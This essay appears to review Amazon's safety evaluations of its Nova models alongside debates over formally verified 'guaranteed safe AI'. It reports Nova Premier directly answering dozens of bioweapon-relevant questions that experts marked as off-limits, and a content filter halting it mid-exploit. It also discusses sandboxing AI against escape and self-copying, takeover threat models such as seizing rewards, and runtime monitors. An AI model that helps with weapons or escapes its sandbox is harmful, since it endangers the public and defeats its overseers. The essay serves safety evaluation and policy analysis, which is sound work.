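*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports the Nova Responsible AI team's first full evaluation under the framework. The team concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release.

The most worrying results came from an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, which selected 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Three experts independently scored each answer. Nova Premier refused 17 per cent of the questions, partly deflected 18 per cent and directly answered the other 65 per cent, or 78 questions. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. On average, they scored the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

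Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon's judgement that the model was safe therefore depended on accurate answers not being enough to produce a working weapon. Refusals could not support that judgement, because the model had answered most of the questions it should have refused. Nemesys called the analysis exploratory and limited, and Amazon promised more rigorous studies of later models.

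In the cyber tests, Nova Premier scored higher on security knowledge than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did not solve more of the 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Amazon's security specialists also tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. The model declined or its content filters intervened when the requests became more advanced.

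These results are better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's maximum capability. In one challenge, Nova Premier worked out how to turn a Python file-loading feature into an attack, but a filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues attribute its failure to complete some other challenges to safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the model might have solved more challenges without its safeguards, so the unchanged score does not show that its abilities were unchanged. The framework separates evaluations of capability from evaluations of safeguards to avoid this confusion.

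### Nova 2.0 Lite

In January 2026 the same team published Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The model is one of the most capable reasoning models in the second Nova generation, despite its name. Its scores on tests related to weapons were close to Nova Premier's:

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
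|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| The same, with written answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on the last test, even with internet access, so both of the newer models beat them. Amazon therefore cannot consider the models safe on the grounds that they know too little virology. Their scores don't mean that either could guide a beginner to a weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill.

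Nemesys then ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model was below the overall threshold for these kinds of weapons, but found a "meaningful" uplift for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring on the relevant topics. The framework requires extra safeguards only for a model that reaches a threshold, so Amazon did more than its own rules required.

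This study is the most useful evidence in either evaluation because it measured what people achieved with the model's help. However, it could not rule out rare successes. In a hypothetical study where none of 400 people using the model produced a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7,500 in a million. Real attackers might also have more time, skill and determination than volunteers.

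On the cyber challenges, Nova 2.0 Lite improved on Nova 1.0 Pro by 7.5 per cent, which probably means it solved three more of the 40. Most of the gains were on easy challenges, and it often needed guidance. Testers also connected it to Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks. They first let it work alone, then gave it more information where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. The model gave slight help with attacks on cloud systems but, in Amazon's judgement, would not enable a moderately skilled person to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

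Elsewhere, the evaluation describes the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert", which is harder to meet than the framework's "moderately skilled actor". A model that could help a computer science graduate but not a beginner would cross only the framework's version. The final judgement uses that version, but a safety threshold should have only one wording.

Krishna and colleagues also tend to treat the model's failures as signs of good behaviour. They write that its capabilities "naturally align with legitimate security education" because it rarely turned its analysis into a working attack. In one case, it got the size of a piece of data wrong, using 4 bytes instead of 8, and so never found the hidden text. A more capable successor might not make that mistake.

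To test for automated AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks in which an agent edits code and runs experiments within a fixed computing budget. For both Nova models, METR reviewed the evidence on this threshold and Nemesys reviewed the evidence on weapons. According to Amazon, the outside reviewers agreed that both models were safe to release with their existing safeguards.

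### Outside assessments of the framework

METR knows the framework well but is not a detached critic, because it gave Amazon feedback while the company was writing the policy and later reviewed test results under it. METR's comparison of the twelve companies' policies describes their common elements, such as capability thresholds and commitments to test for them. Amazon's policy includes these elements, so it follows industry practice, but this does not show that its thresholds are set at the right level.

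Other outside work has focused on what Amazon discloses. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* scores the company's openness about Nova and credits it, for example, for naming the methods it used to acquire training data. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* treats Amazon as a provider of general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires such providers to publish a summary of their training data, but the reviewers could not find one for Nova 2. The OECD publishes a more favourable account in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but Amazon wrote that account itself.

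### Why Amazon tests its models instead of proving them safe

A defender of Amazon would say that nobody yet knows how to state "this model does not help anyone build a weapon" as a formal property. A proof would have to show that, for every prompt, the model's answer falls outside some set of harmful answers. The first difficulty is defining that set. Advice on growing bacteria may be routine for a brewer but valuable to a terrorist, and a series of harmless answers may together be dangerous. Amazon's threshold also depends on what the person could have learned elsewhere, which is not a property of the answer.

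Even with a perfect definition of H, the network itself would be hard to verify. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and nobody wrote them to follow a design that a proof could use. Researchers can verify some properties of much smaller networks, such as that tiny changes to an image never alter the label the network gives it, but these methods are far from covering every conversation with a large language model.

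This defence is sound for Amazon's three thresholds. Testing is the available evidence, and the uplift studies examine what people do with an AI system's output, which none of Amazon's proofs cover. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scales, however, the evidence is weak. Benchmarks are a standard set of tests, which is level 2 for verifiers, and most red-teaming is closer to the ad hoc testing of level 1. The specification is ordinary English that experts interpret, and there is no explicit world model. Amazon's evidence is therefore weakest for the dangers that prompted the guaranteed safe AI programme, while the strongest guarantees it has obtained are for narrow properties of conventional software.

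The defence does not explain why formal methods should stay in the appendix. Some of the framework's safeguards are conventional software with properties that Amazon already knows how to specify. Zelkova could prove that nobody outside a named group can read an unreleased model's weight files. A verified gateway could stop an AI research agent from starting a large training run without a person's approval. Engineers could also try to prove that every answer from a model on Amazon's servers passes through the content filter before it reaches a user. Even then, Amazon would still have to test whether the filter recognises dangerous answers.

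## Which people, funders and aims the two efforts share

Amazon's logicians and the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI come from the same small field, and a few people connect the two efforts. But Amazon is not known to have funded guaranteed safe AI or to have run a joint project with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared.

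### Clark Barrett and Kathleen Fisher

Clark Barrett is the most direct link. He is a developer of cvc5 and an Amazon Scholar, the company's title for academics who work for it part-time. He also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple and others. The paper lists his affiliation as Stanford, so his co-authorship is evidence of his own views, not Amazon's.

In early 2026 Barrett co-founded a verification company, &Truth, with the computer scientist Ilya Sergey and the former investment executive Chris Hsu. It raised $70 million in its first large funding round, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company plans to use the proof assistant Lean to prove AI-generated software correct. This aim is closer to Amazon's work on AI-written code than to the 2024 paper's larger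 goal of guaranteeing what an AI system does to the world.

Kathleen Fisher links Cook's field to ARIA. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, she led High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a project that applied formal methods to military equipment, including a helicopter. She and Cook discussed AI and formal methods on The Cognitive Revolution in December 2025. ARIA had already chosen her as its next chief executive, and *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reported that she would start in February 2026. On 8 September 2026 she appeared before a House of Lords committee as chief executive and defended the agency's partnerships with American organisations (*Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

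The podcast conversation shows how much technical history the two efforts have in common, though it is weak evidence of a shared project. Fisher traced both HACMS and Amazon's work to the same improvement in solvers, which let computers do much of the hard reasoning automatically. Cook told All Things Distributed that interest in autoformalization was among the most promising developments in AI reliability, and gave DARPA's expMath programme as an example.

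### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million of funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the programme's aim as showing that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical systems, including cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as railway signals.

Researchers in the programme's theoretical strand design languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. The languages have to express several kinds of uncertainty, including cases where nobody can put a reliable probability on an event. Researchers in other strands build a software platform for these languages, study how organisations might adopt it, and apply the methods.

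In 2026 ARIA listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. One of the active projects, on the formal certification of AI agents, belongs to Alessandro Abate of Oxford, another author of the 2024 paper. ARIA was also accepting rolling applications for cybersecurity work.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme says it aims to use AI agents to verify other systems, much as Amazon's engineers now use language models to find proofs about their own code. ARIA still intends to use its languages later to verify AI systems themselves. These languages are harder to design than any Amazon has needed so far because they must account for uncertain outcomes. Amazon's Cedar doesn't need to do this, since a Cedar policy either permits a request or refuses it.

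### What each effort is meant to prevent

Cook describes Amazon's aim as trust. He told All Things Distributed that a lack of trust often stops customers from deploying AI tools, and that his group's work gets funded because customers ask for it. He thinks that someone using AI to write poetry needs no trust in it, while a bank needs a great deal, because an agent that misbehaves at the scale of a bank could badly harm the bank and its customers.

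Cook's favourite example on the podcast was a homeowner in Portland, Oregon, who wants to build a small house in the back garden. Under the city's rules, how close the house may stand to the boundary depends on its height. A chatbot could explain the rules in seconds, but nobody would build based only on its answer, so people who can afford it hire an architect. Cook hopes that Automated Reasoning checks will make such answers reliable enough to act on. He also thinks a city that had its rules in logic could rerun past questions under a proposed rule change to see whose answers would differ.

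These are real benefits, and the harms they guard against are wrong answers, broken rules and lost money. Dalrymple and colleagues start from the possibility that AI systems could threaten human survival or permanently take control away from people. They summarise three arguments for taking it seriously:

- Developers have to specify what they want from a system, and what they specify tends to differ from what they intend.
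- In a conflict of interests, greater intelligence is a large advantage, so people would probably lose to much more intelligent systems that did not share their interests.
- A system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal. If it learns from rewards, for instance, it might seize control of the rewards.

Amazon's engineers know the first problem well, since Cook calls the specification the hardest part of verification. The company's case for its products includes nothing like the other two. A gateway gives some protection against them because it blocks a forbidden call whatever the agent's motive, but AWS chose its examples with misread policies in mind.

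The aims overlap most in cybersecurity. Fisher said on the podcast that AI helps attackers of all kinds, from beginners to governments, and that some of the best reverse engineers she knows were shocked by how much it could do. She compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She and Cook both expect AI to help fix this by rewriting old programs and proving the new versions correct. Fisher thinks that if society committed fully to this work, almost all remaining vulnerabilities would soon come from hardware and people.

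Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want secure infrastructure for the additional reason that it would be harder for a rogue AI system to take over. Amazon's verified encryption and hypervisor code serves that purpose too, whatever the company's motive for building it.

### Sandboxing AI in a commercial market

Near the end of the podcast, the host asked whether software could become secure enough to guarantee that an AI system would not hack its way out and copy itself elsewhere. Fisher answered that formal methods would help anyone wholly focused on containing "a super aggressive AI". Cook agreed, and said that virtualization, sandboxing (limiting what a program can reach) and policies for AI were "definitely the frontier" of his group's current work. He had come to the recording from a meeting on the subject.

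This is the closest Cook comes to the concerns of the 2024 paper. It also fits what Amazon has built, since an agent would be in a fairly strong sandbox if it ran inside a verified virtual machine and could get out only through a verified gateway.

Cook was less hopeful about how people would use it. In his view, every safety technology leads people to take more risks, just as safer cars let them drive faster. He recalled a former employer that had kept device drivers separate from the core of its operating system so that a faulty driver could not crash the whole machine. This slowed some games, so the company moved the drivers into the core and lost the protection.

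This could cancel the benefit of a sandbox. For example, suppose verification cuts the chance of a serious incident from one in a million tasks to one in ten million, and companies respond by giving their agents 20 times as many tasks. The expected number of incidents would double, even though each task would be ten times safer.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile for refunds and zoning questions, because the benefits have grown twentyfold, but it is a bad one if a single incident could be catastrophic. Amazon's products are especially exposed to this effect because they are sold as a way for companies to deploy agents they would otherwise hold back.

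Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society set a limit on total harm, for example a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Under such a limit, a company that wanted to run 20 times as many tasks would first have to make each one 20 times safer. Cook puts more faith in buyers. He expects them to reward secure products, as he does by paying extra for computers and phones from makers with a good reputation for security. Fisher thinks the tools already exist or soon will, but the motivation is missing. She wants a public benchmark that would push AI companies to compete on the security of the code their models write.

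Competition of this kind works when a bad product harms its buyer. A bank whose agent leaks its customers' records will lose business. If an AI system escaped and damaged a power grid, most of the victims would not have chosen that system or its sandbox, so the market would give its maker much weaker reasons to prevent the damage.

### Dickson's case against proofs about the physical world

Even a perfect sandbox would not settle what an AI system may safely do outside it. The 2024 paper proposes verifying the system's actions against a model of the world, and compares the change it calls for with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

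Andrew Dickson, in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also brings up bridges, to the opposite effect. Structural engineers use models to estimate whether a bridge will stand, and nobody treats the estimate as a proof. Dickson raises five objections to the idea that proofs could protect people from the most serious AI threats in the near future:

1. Proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to check the computer that guided the Perseverance rover down to Mars for design errors. They did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.
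2. The worst threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless could require a simulation of its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a person has about 36 trillion cells.
3. A model also needs data about how things stand at the start. Researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.
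4. AI may not help in time. A system able to solve these modelling problems might itself be as dangerous as the systems that the proofs were supposed to control.
5. People cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesiser may have a hidden defect, and someone talking to a chatbot over the internet has no way to see which program is answering.

Dickson also accuses the field of promising a failure rate of zero. That charge fits the 2024 paper much less well than an earlier one by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who called proof the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee.

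### Models that are accurate without being exact

Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, replies to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She concedes that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. She argues that a model doesn't have to, as long as it is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more.

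Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 50 degrees. Nobody knows exactly how fast the tank warms, but engineers are confident that full heat adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. If T is the temperature now, the model's only claim about the next minute is

T + 1 ≤ new temperature ≤ T + 3

Starting from 43 degrees, two minutes of full heat will bring the tank to between 45 and 49. The verifier can therefore approve two minutes without knowing the exact warming rate or the state of every molecule. It has to reject a third minute because the temperature might reach 52. If the tank really warms by 2 degrees a minute, a third minute would have been safe, but the verifier rejects it because its model is cautious.

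This is a good answer to the demand for exact physics and complete data, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the range is wide enough. If a faulty valve sometimes lets the tank warm by 4 degrees a minute, two minutes of heat will take it from 43 to 51 degrees. The proof is still valid relative to the model, but the tank has overheated. Engineers can widen the range, and for a tank they can probably find one that reflects the real uncertainty and is still useful. For an unfamiliar virus, such a range might run from no effect to a pandemic, and a verifier using it would reject almost everything.

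Ammann offers two further defences for the case in which the model is wrong. One is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. After the first minute, it would detect that the tank had gone from 43 to 47 degrees, outside the predicted range, and hand control to a simpler backup system. The other is to verify only that the backup could still keep the tank safe. Suppose the backup turns off the heater and the tank stops warming at once. At 46 degrees the AI system may run the heater for another minute, since the tank would reach 49 at worst, but at 47 the tank could reach 50, so the backup takes over. The verifier never has to check more than a step or two ahead, which also answers the complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless.

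Both defences need a warning before the harm and a safe state to return to. Tanks, cars and power grids often have both, but a released virus has neither, nor do instructions for making one once somebody has read them. These defences are therefore weakest against the threats that most alarmed the 2024 paper's authors.

Ammann's own example of a workable simplification has a similar gap. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to represent was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Modelling that contact as three imaginary springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified a limit on the error of this approximation, so the robot is evidence that crude models can support skilled behaviour, but not that they can support a guarantee.

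On the fourth objection, events have at least partly supported Ammann. She expected progress in AI to make formal modelling take much less work, and AI agents have since written millions of lines of machine-checked proof about existing software. Dickson had accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he had doubts about models and specifications, and there is still little evidence on those. In Amazon's experiments, language models often left out part of what a program was supposed to do, even though a program is far easier to describe than a human body.

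Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the biological objection more bluntly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that proofs about dangerous DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Some defenders answer that a synthesiser could do without such proofs if it had to refuse any order for a sequence that was not on an approved list drawn up by a board of biosafety experts. This proposal is much more modest and practical than predicting what a sequence does to people.

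### Which of the objections Amazon avoids

Amazon has applied its methods mostly to policies, programs and tool calls, and this choice removes or weakens four of Dickson's five objections.

| Dickson's objection | How far Amazon avoids it | Where the problem returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are about symbols | Largely, because policies and programs are themselves symbols | Faulty processors, stolen passwords |
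| The threat is too complex to model | Almost entirely, because the specifications stop at the edge of the computer | What people do with the data or money they receive |
| The starting data are unavailable | Largely, because AWS can read its own systems' settings | Facts that a user or a tool reports |
| AI help will come too late | Largely, because language models already find proofs about software | Specifications that leave something out |
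| Nobody can match the proof to the machine | Only in part | Servers that customers cannot inspect |

Amazon avoids the first objection partly because it can rewrite the systems it models, as it did with its authorization engine. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to do the same for more of the world's infrastructure by designing machines from the start to be verifiable. That could work for a pump or a signal box, but not for the human immune system.

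The second objection does not apply to Amazon's work, but only because Amazon tries to prove less. Proving that unauthorized users cannot read a file of virus sequences does not require a model of what the sequences do.

The fifth objection applies to Amazon too. A customer who relies on the Nitro Isolation Engine has to trust that the server runs the code AWS verified. AWS plans outside inspections that would show what it has proved, but they would not show which code a particular server is running.

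Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds dispute guaranteed safe AI's claim that methods like Amazon's can be extended to people, diseases and societies, but they do not object to the kind of work Amazon does. Dickson expects verified code to matter more as AI systems come to run power stations and water treatment plants. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, though he adds that it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

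The list of approved DNA sequences falls between the two. Checking an order against it is the same type of problem as checking a tool call against a Cedar policy, and Amazon's tools could probably prove that the software never passes on a sequence that isn't on the list. The proof wouldn't cover whether the biosafety board was right about every sequence it approved, including any that are dangerous only when joined together. It also wouldn't cover whether the laboratory machine follows its software's instructions, which an inspector would have to check.
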